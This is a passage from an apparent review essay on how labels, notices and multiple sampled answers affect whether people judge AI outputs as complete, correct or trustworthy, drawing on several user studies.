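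Any such test depends on people noticing the label and believing it. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a closely matched AI image. Crediting the photograph to the agency helped people little. When it had no credit, 47.2% later answered that it was AI-generated, compared with 42.9% when the credit appeared beneath it. The question allowed only yes or no, so many may have been guessing.

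About 37% to 39% of readers in each group wanted the outlet's newsletter, whichever image and label they had seen. People who believed the image was AI-generated were less interested, even when it was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that belief matters more than the image's true origin. But the researchers did not assign that belief, and readers who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely to think its images were AI-generated.

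### Labels on examples

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) is the label study closest to learning from examples. Its 844 participants thought of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. Before giving their own idea, they ranked some examples by creativity. Depending on the condition, none, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT, and the rest from earlier participants. The researchers labelled the AI's ideas in only some conditions.

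The labels had no overall effect on how creative or varied people's ideas were. Seeing more AI examples generally increased the resemblance between a person's idea and the AI example most similar to it. Among people who rated their own creativity very low, this increase was smaller when the AI's ideas were labeled. Among those who rated themselves very highly, labels made no reliable difference.

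Someone who treats examples as if a teacher had chosen them might stay close to them, assuming they show what a good answer looks like. If so, the result for people who doubted their creativity would suggest that they took less guidance from an AI's examples than from a person's. But they may instead have thought the AI's ideas were poor, or felt that copying a machine was cheating. The comparison is also weaker than it seems, because the introduction had told everyone that some examples would come from ChatGPT, so participants who saw no labels could have guessed which ones.

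A resemblance between participants' ideas and the examples shows only that the examples influenced them. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't ask what participants thought the examples represented. They could have asked participants to predict ChatGPT's next ten ideas, or to estimate how many people would think of each one.

### Several answers at once

The simplest way to show that an answer is one of many is to display more than one. In one experiment, researchers asked 252 people in Britain and the United States which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the United Kingdom, the correct answer at the time, and others gave Germany. People who received several passages were also told why there was more than one.

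When passages disagreed, people thought less of the AI's ability and were less likely to adopt its answer. Among those whose first answer differed from the AI's, 14 of 15 who read a single passage switched to its answer, as did 40 of 42 who read two or three passages that agreed. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer.

Participants also answered three questions about what they had read. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. But when the researchers controlled for other differences, such as how many passages were correct, disagreement was associated with higher scores among people who read two passages, though not among those who read three. Several participants wrote that the conflict had made them stop and think, and the researchers suspect that three passages were too many to read carefully.

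The researchers call these scores comprehension, but the scores also depended on whether the answer was correct. Someone who perfectly understood passages that all named Germany still lost a point for answering "Germany". So part of the apparent gain in comprehension may be a gain in choosing the right country.

Comments from some participants who saw three passages show that they chose the answer that appeared most often. One was confident in Germany because it had come up in two of the three. This treats the passages as samples, which moves away from treating a single answer as a teacher's choice. Relying on the majority is risky, though, when all the samples come from one model. If a model gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will be right 78% of the time, but if it gives the right answer 40% of the time, the majority will be right 35% of the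 time.

Other participants took the disagreement as a fault, thinking the AI had been confused by conflicting information or had retrieved something wrong. Few seem to have concluded that a language model normally produces different answers because it draws each token by chance. Showing several answers can thus lower trust in a system without teaching people how it selects what they see.

The experiment also used conflicting main answers, the kind of disagreement least relevant to completeness. The researchers chose this kind because they expected it to have the greatest effect on how people saw the AI. In a preliminary study, they had compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT's answers to the same or a related question. Some pairs had different main answers, while others had the same main answer but different supporting details, or more details in one version.

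Differences in detail would be a better test of whether people think an answer is complete. Suppose a user asks twice for a medicine's side effects and gets two lists of five with three items in common. The lists contain seven different side effects, so neither is complete. If both lists were independent random draws from the full set, the overlap would suggest that the first list had about three fifths of the side effects, and the user could estimate a total of about eight. If the model tends to repeat the same items, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

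### When several answers agree

Showing more answers can make the problem worse when a model strongly favors one answer. If an assistant names oak 95% of the time, three separate answers will all be oak 86% of the time. A user who sees oak three times could easily conclude that hardly any other tree is worth mentioning.

The mushroom problem shows how large the error can be. Suppose three separate answers all name a red mushroom. A user who thinks the assistant draws at random from the covered mushrooms, with repeats allowed, should give the narrow rule a probability of 0.96. But if the assistant names a red mushroom 95% of the time even when the warning covers the whole basket, the correct probability is only 0.54. After one answer, the two probabilities were 0.75 and 0.51, so the error was smaller.

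A display would therefore need to show real alternatives, which separate runs of the same prompt may not produce. Jang and colleagues' results suggest asking for many examples in one reply. The paper on the Nobel experiment proposes reporting the share of a model's outputs that agree. A user who reads that 95 of 100 runs named oak learns how predictable the model is, but could still mistake this for the share of trees that are oaks unless the notice rules that out.

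### Whether people keep reading

Notices are easy to add, and people usually have little other information about how an answer was chosen. A short explanation can change what people infer in a familiar setting. For example, shoppers inferred less from a newspaper's subscription offer when they learned it had been made by accident. The way an assistant selects examples is also fairly constant, so someone who has learned that it usually gives its habitual ones can remember this without reading the notice again.

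People tend to stop noticing warnings that they see all the time. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time risk notices for people using ChatGPT and Claude, cites research in which users paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them. Bo and colleagues doubt that the benefit of their disclaimer would last. Participants in the other experiments saw a label or hedge a few times at most, and Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person a single post. Even so, some of those people said they had missed the label at first. The measured effects are probably closer to the best case than to the effects after a year of daily use.

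Noticing a problem may not be enough either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people worked with a language model after researchers planted false information in its answers. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and accepted false statements even after hesitating over them. A notice that works by making people hesitate would not have helped them much.

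Showing a notice only when something is wrong would slow habituation, but a missing notice could then suggest that the answer is sound. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that if platforms label only some AI-made images, people may take the unlabelled ones as authentic. *Safety Nudges* reports a related problem, that its measure of trust could not fully separate trust in the chatbot from confidence that came from having the notices there.

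The same could happen with lists. Suppose an assistant adds "this list is incomplete" whenever a checking program finds a gap, and a user initially thinks there is a 50% chance that something is missing. If the program catches 95% of gaps and the user sees no notice, the user should lower that chance to about 5%. The most sensitive checker that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes missed nearly two thirds of the incomplete ones. With that checker, the chance should fall only to 40%.

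A notice could also tell users how much an answer leaves out, as in "These are 5 of the 23 side effects in the leaflet." "This is one of many possible answers" might leave them unsure what to conclude, just as people who learned that a program picked its messages at random still didn't know how to adjust their guesses. But the assistant would need the leaflet to give the more specific notice, and if it had the leaflet, it could show the full list.
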